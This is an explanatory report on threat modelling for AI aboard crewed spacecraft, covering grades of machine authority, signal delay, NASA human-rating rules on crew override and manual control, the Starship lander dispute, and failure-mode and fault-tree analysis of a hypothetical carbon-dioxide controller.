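# Threat modelling for AI on crewed space missions: failure modes, autonomy and crew safety

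## What AI does on crewed missions and who can overrule it

Crewed spaceflight has used automatic control since the first flights. Today software points the vehicle, fires its engines, distributes its power and regulates its temperature, while astronauts on board and flight controllers on Earth monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Space agencies and companies now want to add artificial intelligence (AI), for example to diagnose faults, advise on illness or plan engine burns. Threat modelling means identifying each way such a system could harm the crew and what prevents it.

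People on the ground now do much of the work that AI might take over. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work of NASA's flight controllers during a mission into four jobs. They monitor the state of the spacecraft, plan what it will do and when, and execute the plan by sending commands and checking the outcome. They also manage faults, which means finding out whether something is wrong, what caused it and what else it affects. Doing these jobs from Earth has kept crews small and vehicles light, and it works because no crew has gone much farther than the Moon.

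### Kinds of AI and where each has served

People use the word AI for different kinds of software. In a NASA podcast (2026), Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, defined it as software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, but he then also counted the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s as AI. The difference matters for safety because each kind of software fails differently.

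In fixed automation, programmers decide in advance what the software does in each situation. Orion, the capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026, uses this kind of automation. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, the primary flight computers hold over 750,000 lines of code and operate all the spacecraft's systems. The automation keeps working when the link to Earth drops, and the crew can take manual control at any time.

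People also write the instructions for rule-based AI, but these instructions describe the problem, and the software works out a conclusion or a plan from them. The classic form is the expert system, which The Aerospace Corporation (2025) describes as imitating a human expert's decisions, usually through if–then rules. NASA's Johnson Space Center began developing CLIPS, a tool for building expert systems, in 1985.

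For seven months, astronauts on the International Space Station used related planning and fault-management software to run a water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops, work that support teams on the ground normally do. For the analyser, the software covered 70 faults and built plans of up to 6 activities under 10 operating constraints. Frank reports that the software was used 22 times across the two systems, and that crew and software together had an 88% success rate on the analyser. The trial was small, and the planner scheduled activities two to three weeks ahead, which left plenty of time to correct a bad plan. On the ground, an ordinary laptop has run a much larger fault-management system, with about 3,500 failure modes, on data from an uncrewed Orion test flight.

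A learned component, which gets its behaviour from training data, was used on the ground for Artemis II. This machine-learning model uses satellite images of the Sun and its corona to forecast storms of solar particles, a radiation danger to astronauts, up to 24 hours ahead (University of Michigan Engineering, *Providing the Artemis mission with solar radiation forecasts*, 2026). The University of Michigan's *Ahead of the Flare* reports that the forecasts supported the flight, but this is the developer's own account and doesn't measure their accuracy. NASA's list of AI work at Johnson includes other possible learned components, such as software that detects anomalies in telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends home) and software that predicts which component will fail next.

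Language-model assistants are learned components that answer questions or propose actions in ordinary language. NASA used one on the ground to prepare Artemis II. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* reports on a speech in which Troy LeBlanc, Johnson's chief information officer, described the tool, which his staff named Holy Grail. His team built it in November 2025, using Google's AI, to help the safety office prepare recommendations on whether the mission was ready to fly. It searched ten domains of data and produced summaries on demand. LeBlanc said that it did not answer the go or no-go question itself. A summary that leaves out a worrying test result could still mislead the people who do, so a tool used only on the ground can affect crew safety. FedScoop found no entry under the tool's name in NASA's inventory of over 400 AI uses, most of which are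 in the pilot stage or earlier.

Other assistants are further from use. NASA and Microsoft have a prototype that would replace one of the back-room specialists who advise a flight controller. The controller would talk to it over a headset. Microsoft has also demonstrated a medical assistant that used NASA documents to answer questions about a hypothetical sick astronaut, as Axios reported in *AI could be the next space mission copilot* (2026). Astronauts on the station have tried talking assistants as experiments, and this report covers the results later with other tests of AI systems.

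An AI agent works towards a goal in steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Using agents to control a crewed vehicle is only a proposal. Axios reported the idea that Microsoft's agents could rank alerts, suggest remedies and plan engine burns and docking by themselves. The closest example in operation is an uncrewed rover. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance drove routes on Mars that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned from orbital images, according to TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*.

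Long automatic sequences have run on the station, but their length alone does not make them agents. In one demonstration, a single action by an astronaut set off 59 commands that powered up an experiment rack, with fault detection and recovery built in. This was fixed automation because people had written the sequence in advance.

### Hazards, faults and threats

A warning on Artemis II helps explain the basic safety terms. About 15 minutes before the engine burn that would send Orion to the Moon, the crew received a message that the spacecraft might have a cabin leak (Dobrijevic, *'Cabin leak suspected'*, 2026). Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen wondered whether they would have to call off the trip, put on their spacesuits and find a way home within a day (Folhapress, *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2*, 2026). Houston then confirmed good cabin pressure,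 which matched what the crew saw on board, and the burn went ahead.

Suppose the leak had been real. The definitions below come from NASA's (2023) technical standard for human-rating, the process of making sure a space system can carry people safely.

- A hazard is a state or set of conditions that could cause harm. Here it is the falling cabin pressure.
- A fault is an undesired system state, or the immediate cause of a failure. A misaligned seal is a fault. NASA counts software anomalies as faults as well, so a false leak warning is one even when the cabin is sound.
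- A failure is the inability to perform a required function within specified limits. The seal has failed once it no longer holds pressure. Faults low down in a system can lead to failures higher up.
- A catastrophic event is the death or permanent disability of a crew member or passenger, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to it.
- Failure tolerance is the ability to sustain a certain number of failures and keep the capability. A second, independent seal would provide it.

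Orion tolerates computer failures by running four flight computer modules that continually check their operations against each other. If one module's results differ from the others', it stops all its outputs, resets itself, gets the current state of the flight from the others and rejoins them within 22 seconds. This works well against a radiation hit on one module, but much less well against an error in the software that all four run. Such an error would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Orion therefore also carries a different computer with independently developed software, an approach engineers call dissimilar redundancy.

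All these terms come from safety analysis, the study of how accidents happen. Safety analysts mostly assume that parts break by chance and that people make honest mistakes. Security analysts assume an attacker who picks the target and the moment. Threat modelling for AI on a crewed spacecraft combines the two, because the crew can suffer the same harm from an accident or an attack. A pressure reading may be wrong because the sensor has drifted or because somebody has tampered with the data. A language-model assistant may name the wrong valve because a manual is out of date or because somebody planted a false page in it.

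Accidents and attacks call for different protections, though. Two sensors seldom break by chance in the same minute, so a second sensor is a good defence against accidents. But an attacker who can alter the software that reads both sensors can bypass that defence in one step. An analyst who considered only accidents would overestimate how much protection the second sensor gives.

### Four grades of authority

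Knowing what kind of software is on board does not tell us what it is allowed to do. Murphy said in the NASA podcast that the agency does not really have AI making decisions for it at this time. If AI means learned software, his first definition, that fits the uses on Artemis II, where this newest kind of software has the least power over the vehicle. Orion's flight software, which is the oldest kind and does not learn, has the most. It constantly opens valves and fires thrusters without human approval for each command.

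Machine authority can be divided into four grades. The example at each grade is the leak warning, and the action to be decided is calling off the burn to the Moon.

1. Advise. The software reports a suspected leak and perhaps recommends calling off the burn. People do the rest. The warning on Artemis II worked at this grade.
2. Act after approval. The software prepares the cancellation and waits for someone to confirm it. If nobody answers, the burn goes ahead.
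3. Act unless vetoed. The software announces that it will cancel in, say, two minutes. If nobody answers, the burn does not happen.
4. Act without a veto. The software cancels the burn at once and tells the crew afterwards.

The biggest step is from the second grade to the third, where the machine stops needing the crew's approval and instead proceeds unless they object. If the crew is asleep, busy or confused and doesn't respond, the machine is blocked at the second grade but can act at the third.

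Which grade is safest depends on the kind of error. On Artemis II the alarm was false, so software at the fourth grade would have abandoned a sound mission, and software at the third would have done the same unless somebody had objected in time. Had the leak been real and the crew distracted, four people would have headed towards the Moon in a leaking cabin under either of the first two grades. No grade removes both risks, so designers have to estimate how often the alarm is wrong, how often people miss a real one, and how serious each mistake would be.

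Grades apply to individual actions, not to whole machines. When the output of one of Orion's flight computer modules differs from the others', the module silences itself without human approval. That action is fourth grade, but the crew can still take over the spacecraft. NASA has two terms for that power. Override means taking precedence over the system's control functions, and manual control means bypassing the automation to steer or operate something directly. The crew may still have an override at the fourth grade, but they can use it only after the machine has acted, and some results, such as missing the time for a burn, are hard to reverse. The next section covers the rule that gives crews an override.

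### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" has different meanings in spaceflight and AI. NASA's human-rating standard uses it for a space system that can operate independently of Earth, without communicating with mission control or getting real-time support from it. The standard uses "automated" for automatic as opposed to human control. In most writing on AI, an autonomous system is one that acts independently of people.

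An operation can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. Astronauts who steer by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, are operating autonomously in NASA's sense, although no machine is deciding anything. A program in Houston that commanded a spacecraft's valves without human approval would be autonomous in the AI sense, but it would make the spacecraft less autonomous in NASA's sense. Sometimes both meanings apply. Frank describes a requirement for Gateway, the station that NASA was then planning near the Moon, to run for up to 21 days without ground communications while no crew was aboard.

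From here on, autonomy means a machine's freedom to decide and act without human approval. Earth-independent operation means running without contact with Earth, whether the crew or a machine does the work. A plan for Mars that calls for "autonomous" systems may well require only Earth-independent operation, and a well-trained crew with good displays could provide part of that.

### Signal delay and time to effect

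The usual argument for moving decisions on board is that distance delays communication with Earth. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The space station orbits about 430 kilometres up, so a direct signal takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, while one sent through a relay satellite in high orbit takes about a quarter of a second. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds each way, and a question and its answer take 2.6 seconds. When Mars is at its farthest, a signal takes up to 24 minutes each way, and an exchange takes up to 48 minutes, according to TechTarget.

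A delay is only long or short in comparison with the time to effect, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. A responder can help if

$$T > t_{detect} + 2d + t_{decide} + t_{act}$$

where T is the time to effect, d is the one-way signal delay, and the other terms are the times needed to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it. For the crew, or for a machine on board, d is practically zero.

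A crew can stop some cabin leaks by closing off one section of the spacecraft. In an illustrative case where the leak is real, sensors detect it in 5 seconds, flight controllers take 8 minutes to agree on a response, astronauts alone take 4 minutes, and closing the section by hand takes 2 minutes. If flight controllers decide, the whole response takes about 10 minutes near the Earth or the Moon and 58 minutes at Mars. A crew deciding alone needs about 6 minutes anywhere. An automatic valve with simple software does the whole job in under 10 seconds.

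| Time to effect of the leak | Who can respond near the Earth or the Moon | Who can respond at Mars, farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Ground, crew or machine | Ground, crew or machine |
| 15 minutes | Ground, crew or machine | Crew or machine |
| 30 seconds | Machine only | Machine only |

Distance from Earth changes only the middle row. Very fast faults need an automated response even in low Earth orbit, which is one reason fixed automation is already so widespread. Slow faults leave time for help from Houston even at Mars. The case for more capable AI on board is strongest for the faults in between, because a distant crew loses the control room's help and a handful of people must do what large teams do today.

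Ground trials give limited support to this. Frank describes simulated missions in a mock-up habitat with communication delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. The mental workload of crews and flight controllers generally rose with the delay. Planning tools, fault-management tools, and better displays and communication procedures reduced it. The 300-second Mars delay was only about a fifth of the longest delay that TechTarget gives.

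Time to effect also changes during a flight, because the way home gets longer. Infobae's *Fue más asombroso de lo esperado* (2026) reports that Reid Wiseman, the commander of Artemis II, reckoned early on that the crew could be back on Earth in 45 minutes if something went wrong. A later manoeuvre raised the low point of the orbit and ruled out an immediate return, even before the burn to the Moon. A leak that is a nuisance 45 minutes from home may be deadly several days away. A few minutes can also matter. Victor Glover, the pilot, recalled that the same warning could have changed everything had it come five minutes later, Dobrijevic writes.

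TechTarget's report presents generative AI as an operational necessity for Mars because it can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that someone or something on board must be able to respond when Earth cannot. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that today's AI is not fit for that role because it is not yet intelligent enough to cope with the unknown and keep travellers safe. Murphy says in TechTarget's report that humans have the final say in settings with little margin for error.

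At Mars, those humans will often have to be the crew. Suppose software there may close off a leaking section unless someone objects within two minutes. Houston would learn of the plan up to 24 minutes later, too late to object. Only the astronauts could veto it, and if they slept through the alarm, the software would in effect be working at the fourth grade, whatever its designers had intended.

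## What human-rating rules and audits say about automation

NASA's 2023 human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, requires a crewed spacecraft to act without the crew in some emergencies and, with a few exceptions, to let the crew overrule it. The standard applies to spacecraft that NASA develops or operates and to company spacecraft that fly NASA missions. NASA carried these requirements over unchanged from an older document, NPR 8705.2, and none of them mentions machine learning. But they apply to any software that could kill a crew, including trained models, so they already limit what AI may do on board.

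### The clauses that matter for AI

| Clause | What the spacecraft must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.1 | Survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event | Exempts primary structure and pressure vessel walls, and other hazards if senior safety officials agree |
| 4.3.3 | Survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator | Analysis may call for more than one |
| 4.3.5 | Be able to mitigate hazardous behaviour of critical software | The method depends on the flight phase and the time to effect |
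| 4.3.9 | Keep vital functions running without help from Earth | None in the clause |
| 4.4.2 | Let the crew override higher-level automation | Does not apply if the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophic event |
| 4.5.1 | Let the crew steer by hand | Exempts the climb through Earth's atmosphere if heat and structural loads leave no benefit |
| 4.7.1.3 | Abort a launch automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure | Some failures give no warning that sensors can detect |

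NASA warns that redundancy alone does not satisfy clause 4.3.1, because identical units are open to common-cause failure. Even dissimilar backups must be physically separate. If the power for every backup runs through one conduit, a single cut disables them all. The Russian Soyuz capsule has a dissimilar backup for its return to Earth, a simpler ballistic entry that it can use if its main attitude control fails.

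The same reasoning applies to AI, because two copies of one trained model would probably misread an unfamiliar sensor pattern in the same way. Designers also cannot count emergency equipment towards failure tolerance, so a cabin-pressure controller that might open the wrong valve is not acceptable just because the crew have pressure suits.

Clause 4.3.3 requires the spacecraft's design to prevent an operator's slip from killing anyone, even after one system failure. An operator is anyone who commands or interacts with the spacecraft during the mission, including flight controllers on Earth. If an AI assistant proposes a command that would vent a module, an astronaut could press "confirm" by accident. The design could guard against this by requiring a second, separate action.

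The clause covers only inadvertent actions by operators, who are human by definition. It therefore does not cover errors by the AI itself, or an astronaut who believes a wrong recommendation and deliberately confirms it. To guard against persuasive wrong answers, a designer has to rely mainly on clause 4.3.5.

That clause covers critical software, meaning any software on the spacecraft or in ground control whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. An assistant that tells the crew which valve to close may well be critical, even if it cannot operate the valve itself, while one that only finds recipes is not. NASA concedes in its explanation of the clause that engineers can rarely prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour, so they must test it thoroughly and also give the spacecraft a way to cope when such behaviour occurs. This applies at least as strongly to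 a learned component, because its developers did not write its behaviour line by line.

Clause 4.3.9 requires Earth-independent operation, which a trained crew could in principle provide by hand. NASA's software engineering handbook extends the requirement to functions that must run without the crew's intervention, and tells designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. On that reading, some automation is compulsory, since the equipment that removes carbon dioxide, for example, has to keep working while everyone is asleep or ill.

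### Why the rules demand both automation and override

When a rocket is failing, the time to effect may be too short for anyone to read a display and decide, so NASA's clause 4.7.1.3 requires the spacecraft to start the abort by itself. This is the fourth grade of authority, in which the system acts without a veto. NASA also requires that the crew and ground controllers can each start an abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

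Under clause 4.4.2, the crew must also be able to override automated abort initiation and automatic changes of mode or configuration. Otherwise, a false alarm could trigger an abort from a healthy rocket. The exception is when taking over would itself be deadly. For example, once escape motors are pulling a capsule away from an exploding rocket, cancelling the escape could leave the crew beside the explosion.

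To use the exception, a company would have to show that switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe, not just that its software flies better than people. The programme's managers and NASA's technical authorities, who oversee safety independently of the programme, decide how to apply the clause and record their decision in the certification plan. So people on the ground mostly decide, long before launch, when the crew will have an override.

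Clause 4.5.1 separately gives the crew the power to fly the vehicle by hand. Guidance works out where the spacecraft should go, and flight control turns that path into commands for engines and thrusters. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and instruct flight control directly, for any path the vehicle can fly. The strongest arrangement is an independent flight control system that bypasses failures in guidance, navigation and flight control.

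NASA does not count it as manual control if the crew can only choose from options selected by the guidance system. Suppose a lander's computer shows the crew three landing sites it has identified as safe and flies to whichever one they pick. If all three turn out to be covered with boulders, the crew need to be able to go somewhere else.

The minimum arrangement protects against bad guidance, but the crew and the automation still depend on the same flight control software. If that software crashes, the pilot's stick may do nothing. We therefore learn little about which failures the crew could survive from being told only that a vehicle "has manual control".

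Manual control is also expensive to provide, because the company in effect has to build and test a second way of flying the spacecraft. The spacecraft must normally reach the top level of the Cooper–Harper scale, on which pilots rate how easily a vehicle handles. Pilots also need displays, instruments, video or windows to see what is happening, and engineers have to check these in a cockpit.

NASA's human-rating standard requires crew control where the mission needs it or where it would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. It does not require manual control of everything. For example, if a computer meters propellant through several valves in a way no person could match, the crew can instead have a throttle that moves the valves together to increase or decrease thrust.

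### What changes beyond low Earth orbit

A second NASA document, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003 Revision B; Bayt, 2024), covers missions to the Moon and beyond. It applies to lunar landers, but Orion, its rocket and its ground systems stay under the older NPR 8705.2. The new document keeps most of the clauses above and adds detail about software.

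The most important addition concerns common-cause failure in software. If one unexpected condition, such as a division by zero, stops every computer at once, the only fix may be to restart them, which can take more time than the crew have.

Bayt gives designers three ways to handle this. The preferred way is to provide a second, fully working set of capabilities, which may include dissimilar software. If there is enough time, designers can plan to recover the software before anyone is hurt. If neither is practical, the programme can ask to accept the risk, but must explain why it is acceptable. This includes the risk during "blackout zones", stretches of flight in which no remedy would work in time.

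Suppose all of a lander's computers crash 15 seconds before touchdown and need 20 seconds to restart, so they cannot recover in time. A different program on a separate computer might finish the landing. A pilot might too, but only if the manual controls do not run through the crashed computers. In that case, manual control would be a form of dissimilar redundancy.

The document also requires automation more explicitly. Once a lander has started its climb from the Moon, it must be able to complete the manoeuvre without the crew or any outside communication, because the forces of the climb might briefly incapacitate the astronauts, or they might be unable to enter commands fast enough. The clause's explanation preserves their ability to override the manoeuvre and fly it themselves.

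The document's general goal is for critical functions to be fully independent of external control. However, the spacecraft may not need to control a hazard independently of Earth if the hazard takes a long time to cause harm and the crew have a vehicle to go home in.

HEOMD-003 also ranks ways to handle human error. Designers should first try to prevent a mistake, then make it less likely and easier to correct, and only then limit the damage. For an assistant that proposes commands, blocking a deadly command would rank above displaying a warning beside it.

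The main text of the manual-control clause in HEOMD-003 has no exceptions, but its notes exempt the climb through Earth's atmosphere and phases with no active control, such as descent under passive parachutes. Neither exemption covers a powered landing on the Moon, so a company that wants to land astronauts there without manual control would need a waiver. The head of NASA's exploration systems directorate would have to endorse it, and the agency's safety chief, chief engineer, chief health and medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center would have to agree.

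### The dispute over landing Starship

SpaceX is developing a version of Starship to carry astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface, and Blue Origin is developing another lander, Blue Moon. In March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, published *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004). The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company's proposed way of landing meets the intent of the manual-control requirement.

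NASA wants manual control to be available in every phase of flight, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The auditors wrote that NASA's own tracking of this risk showed a "worsening trend". SpaceX acknowledged the requirement and said it was committed to meeting it, according to *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026). SpaceX has not openly rejected the rule, so the public dispute is about what counts as compliance.

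The auditors worried that the two sides might reach the critical design review, the main check on a detailed design, without a solution. Automation might then be the only way to land without late changes and further delay. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. The contract has a fixed price, so the company would probably bear much of the cost of a late redesign, which gives it another reason to ask.

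SpaceX's reasoning is hard to find in public. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and both companies have largely been silent about their work on the landers. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) describes SpaceX as wanting to rely almost entirely on automatic guidance, but that is a journalist's summary, not a company statement. The best case for automation therefore has to come from the engineering and NASA's rules.

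That case is serious. The lander is about 52 metres tall, compared with 7 metres for the Apollo lander, and the auditors feared it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. A computer can adjust the engines many times a second. A pilot who takes over late, while still working out what is wrong, might tip a vehicle that would have landed safely. Manual control also needs its own displays, controls and switching software, all of which can fail. NASA accepts, in its explanation of failure tolerance, that extra complexity can make a spacecraft less safe overall.

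NASA has waived its manual-control requirement before, for Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. According to Lega Nerd, SpaceX first wanted only touchscreens, NASA asked for a more direct way to fly, and they settled on manual commands built into the touchscreens. The crew therefore still had a way to fly by hand despite the waiver. NASA OIG counts 12 crewed missions since the capsule was certified in 2020.

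Those crewed missions came after the decision, though. When NASA granted the waiver, it could look at years of flights by the cargo version of Dragon. The auditors noted that Starship will have no comparable record in the conditions of a crewed lunar mission. The task also differs, because a capsule approaching the station can often stop and back away if something looks wrong, while a lander close to the ground is burning fuel to stay up and cannot wait for long.

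The planned test flights will fill only part of this gap. Both companies must first land without a crew, but their test landers need not carry life support or airlocks, and Starship's can also omit the lift that takes astronauts to the surface. The test landers will therefore differ in weight from the vehicles that carry people. NASA originally required only a "skeleton" Starship that did not have to take off again, and later added a lift-off but not a return to orbit. A perfect uncrewed landing would be useful but limited evidence about the landing software, because it would be a single landing by a different configuration.

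The case for manual control starts from the fact that NASA cannot rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon, as NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* points out. If the software encounters terrain or a sensor fault that its designers did not foresee, the astronauts may be the only dissimilar backup on board. The auditors also cited the use of manual control on all the Apollo landings, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. That record shows that people can do the job, but it is weaker evidence that they would do it better than modern software. Later sections cover past interventions and the arithmetic of crew takeovers.

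The Crew Dragon waiver is a weak precedent for a first Starship landing because it relied on flight experience that Starship lacks. Each successful automatic landing would strengthen the precedent. The argument for manual control depends on how the controls are designed. They could save a crew from a software crash if they bypass the failed computer, but not if they only let the crew choose another landing site.

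NASA agreed to the two recommendations on crew safety, which were to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers and to update the analyses of how crews would survive an emergency. Agreeing to review the waiver does not commit NASA to granting or refusing another. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as open. At the time of the audit, Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control on its own lander.

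NASA has changed its mission plans since the auditors' report. Artemis III will now test docking in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV, which NASA hopes to fly in 2028, will make the first landing. In October 2026, NASA announced that Starship will meet Orion in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon. The agency also said it will certify the landers before they carry crews. The auditors called manual control a key element of that certification, according to ArcaMax. NASA will need either a manual control design it accepts or a waiver by then.

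### Where learned components fit

The Starship dispute is about automatic landing, which need not involve machine learning. A learned component would also be harder to verify. With ordinary flight software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. A trained model has no specific line of code for closing a valve when pressure falls. Its response depends on millions of numbers set during training, and good results on one set of cases do not guarantee a good result on a case unlike them.

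SSP 50038, the space station's standard for computers that control hazardous equipment, separates functions that must work, such as a fan that clears carbon dioxide, from functions that must not work at the wrong time, such as a thruster that could fire while an astronaut is outside beside it. As in other older rules, the designer is expected to know the system's safe states, to check that the right conditions hold before a hazardous command runs, and to stop one error from setting off the hazard.

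Engineers cannot easily get those assurances from a learned component's own workings, but they can often build them into the system around it. If a model proposes firing a thruster, for example, ordinary software can block the command unless the airlock is shut, the suits are stowed and a person has armed the thruster separately. The model may still be wrong, but its error alone can no longer cause that accident. Such checks suit functions that must not operate at the wrong time, but help less with functions that must keep operating. Blocking every command from a faulty life-support controller would still leave the crew without air, so that function needs a backup that can do the job. A later section examines run-time monitors built for this purpose.

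Aviation regulators have gone further in their guidance on machine learning. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper that sorts AI by role: assisting people, working with them in a team, or acting with more advanced automation. The paper gives detailed objectives for the first two roles. Under these objectives, developers should define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and verify the model after training and again after installation. The paper covers models that stop learning before they enter service.

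The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in use, and regarded the second as harder to assure. The agency's later *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is broader. It sets out guiding principles for all kinds of automation, and its terms fit new automation into the FAA's existing policies for certifying aircraft and rating pilots. EASA's paper gives developers more guidance on training data and model testing than the FAA's framework does.

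Neither the EASA paper nor the FAA roadmap is binding. An aircraft maker still has to satisfy the ordinary certification rules, and the guidance mainly suggests how a learned component might do so. Europe's space agencies and companies also have a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, published in 2024. Handbooks in the European system of space standards are advisory, so this one binds a project only if a contract requires it.

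NASA's human-rating requirements bind its crewed missions, subject to exemptions and waivers, but they have no clauses written for learned components. The documents that were written for machine learning are mostly advice. A developer could use EASA's methods to build a case that a model meets clause 4.3.5. NASA's technical authorities would still have to judge whether the case was good enough, and the human-rating standard has no threshold for how well a model must perform.

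### Commercial flights without NASA

NASA's standard does not cover private flights unconnected to a NASA mission. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States, but mainly to protect people and property outside the vehicle. Since 2004, Congress has barred it from regulating vehicle design or operation solely to protect the people on board, except in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that came dangerously close to one. In 2024, Congress extended the bar to 1 January 2028.

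Operators must still train their crews and verify that the vehicle's hardware and software work together before carrying passengers. They must also tell passengers in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for them, and obtain their informed consent. The FAA has no general equivalent of NASA's override clause. A company that put a learned component in charge of a landing would have to show that it did not endanger the public, but would not have to give the passengers or crew a way to take over for their own safety unless an earlier accident had led to a specific rule requiring one.

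## Analysing hazards and attacks before flight

NASA requires designers to guard against hazardous behaviour by critical software, but designers have to work out for themselves what that behaviour might be. They do much of this work on paper, before the system is built. Engineers have several methods, and each reveals dangers that the others tend to miss. Applying them all to one machine shows the differences most clearly.

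In this hypothetical example, four astronauts live in a habitat of 100 cubic metres, where a learned controller runs the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The controller sets the fan speed and moves the valves. When electricity is short, it may also switch the removal equipment off temporarily so that other equipment can run. Its developers trained it in a simulator that rewarded clean air and low power use. It acts without asking for approval, but the crew can override it.

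Apart from its learned controller, which is new, the equipment resembles a unit on the International Space Station described in NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*. One bed of absorbent material collects carbon dioxide while another, heated and open to space, releases what it has collected. Valves then swap the two. As a backup, the station also carries lithium hydroxide canisters, which are simple and reliable but work only once. Fixed software, which can be overridden, runs the station's unit and detects its failures, according to *International Space Station (ISS) United States Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly Blower Anomaly* (2001).

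### How long the crew would have

NASA limits carbon dioxide in a cabin to an average of 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, a unit of pressure) over any hour. Ordinary indoor air on Earth contains 0.6 to 0.8 mmHg. Astronauts have reported headaches from about 2.8 mmHg and nausea and poor sleep above 4.5 mmHg, and very high levels are fatal.

An astronaut breathes out about 1.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. If removal stops, the pressure of the gas rises at a rate given by the ideal gas law:

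$$\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta t} = \frac{\dot{m}}{M}\cdot\frac{RT}{V}$$

Here ṁ is the crew's carbon dioxide output (4.16 kg a day for four people), M is the mass of one mole of the gas (0.044 kg), R is the gas constant, T is the temperature (295 kelvin, or 22 °C) and V is the volume of the habitat. The carbon dioxide pressure would rise by about 0.72 mmHg an hour. Starting from 2 mmHg, it would pass NASA's limit after 1.4 hours. After about 18 hours it would reach 14.9 mmHg, the level in the Apollo 13 lunar module before the crew improvised a filter.

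These times are long enough for Houston to help, even at Mars, provided that somebody notices the problem. Sleeping people produce less carbon dioxide, but they can't monitor the displays. If carbon dioxide removal stopped at the start of an eight-hour sleep, the level would reach about 5.7 mmHg by the time the crew woke up. Carbon dioxide could build up much faster in a sleeping compartment. One sleeper in a closed, unventilated space of 2 cubic metres would add almost 6 mmHg every hour, and NASA notes that fixed sensors can miss such local build-ups.

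### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the crew.

| Component and failure | Effect | How people would notice | What compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan motor stops | Air no longer reaches the beds | Fan speed reading, then the cabin alarm | Crew fit canisters |
| Valve jams | The full bed stays in use and stops absorbing | Valve position reading, then the cabin alarm | Crew fit canisters |
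| Carbon dioxide sensor sticks at a low reading | Controller slows the fan | Reading stays flat during exercise | A second sensor |
| Alarm panel loses power | Nobody gets a warning | Panel goes dark | Controller keeps the air clean |

This kind of list is useful because parts break. The station's two American carbon dioxide removal units have had significant trouble with their beds and valves, according to *Overview of International Space Station Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly On-Orbit Operations*, and engineers redesigned several components. In early 2016, a fault in a fan motor controller shut down one unit while the other was already out of action. The Russian unit was in manual mode and not processing air, as Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* reported. Carbon dioxide rose above 3 mmHg but stayed well below dangerous levels.

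The method's weakness is that it considers one failure at a time. In the table, the canisters make up for a broken fan only if the alarm works, and a dead alarm is harmless only while the fan keeps the air clean. The table has no line for the fan and the alarm failing together.

Morris and Massie worked on hazard analysis for Constellation, an earlier NASA programme to return people to the Moon. In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, they write that the method assumes a component receives correct inputs, works in its proper environment and suffers no human error. A learned controller is most likely to go wrong when it receives odd inputs or works in an unfamiliar environment, but this analysis would probably list only one failure for it, "computer stops".

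### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an event that must not happen and asks what could cause it. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, while an AND gate means all must occur.

In the habitat, carbon dioxide reaches a dangerous level if removal stops and the crew do not fit canisters in time. Removal stops if the equipment breaks (S), if its power line fails (P) or if the controller wrongly switches it off (C). The crew do nothing if the alarm breaks (A), if the alarm has no power, or if they miss or misread the warning (L). Suppose the designers have put the alarm on the same power line as the removal equipment. The dangerous event D is then

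$$D = (S \cup P \cup C)\cap(A \cup P \cup L) = P \,\cup\, \big[(S \cup C)\cap(A \cup L)\big]$$

The right-hand side shows the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. Four require two events: S with A, S with L, C with A, and C with L. The fifth is P alone, because one broken power line both stops the removal of carbon dioxide and silences the warning about it.

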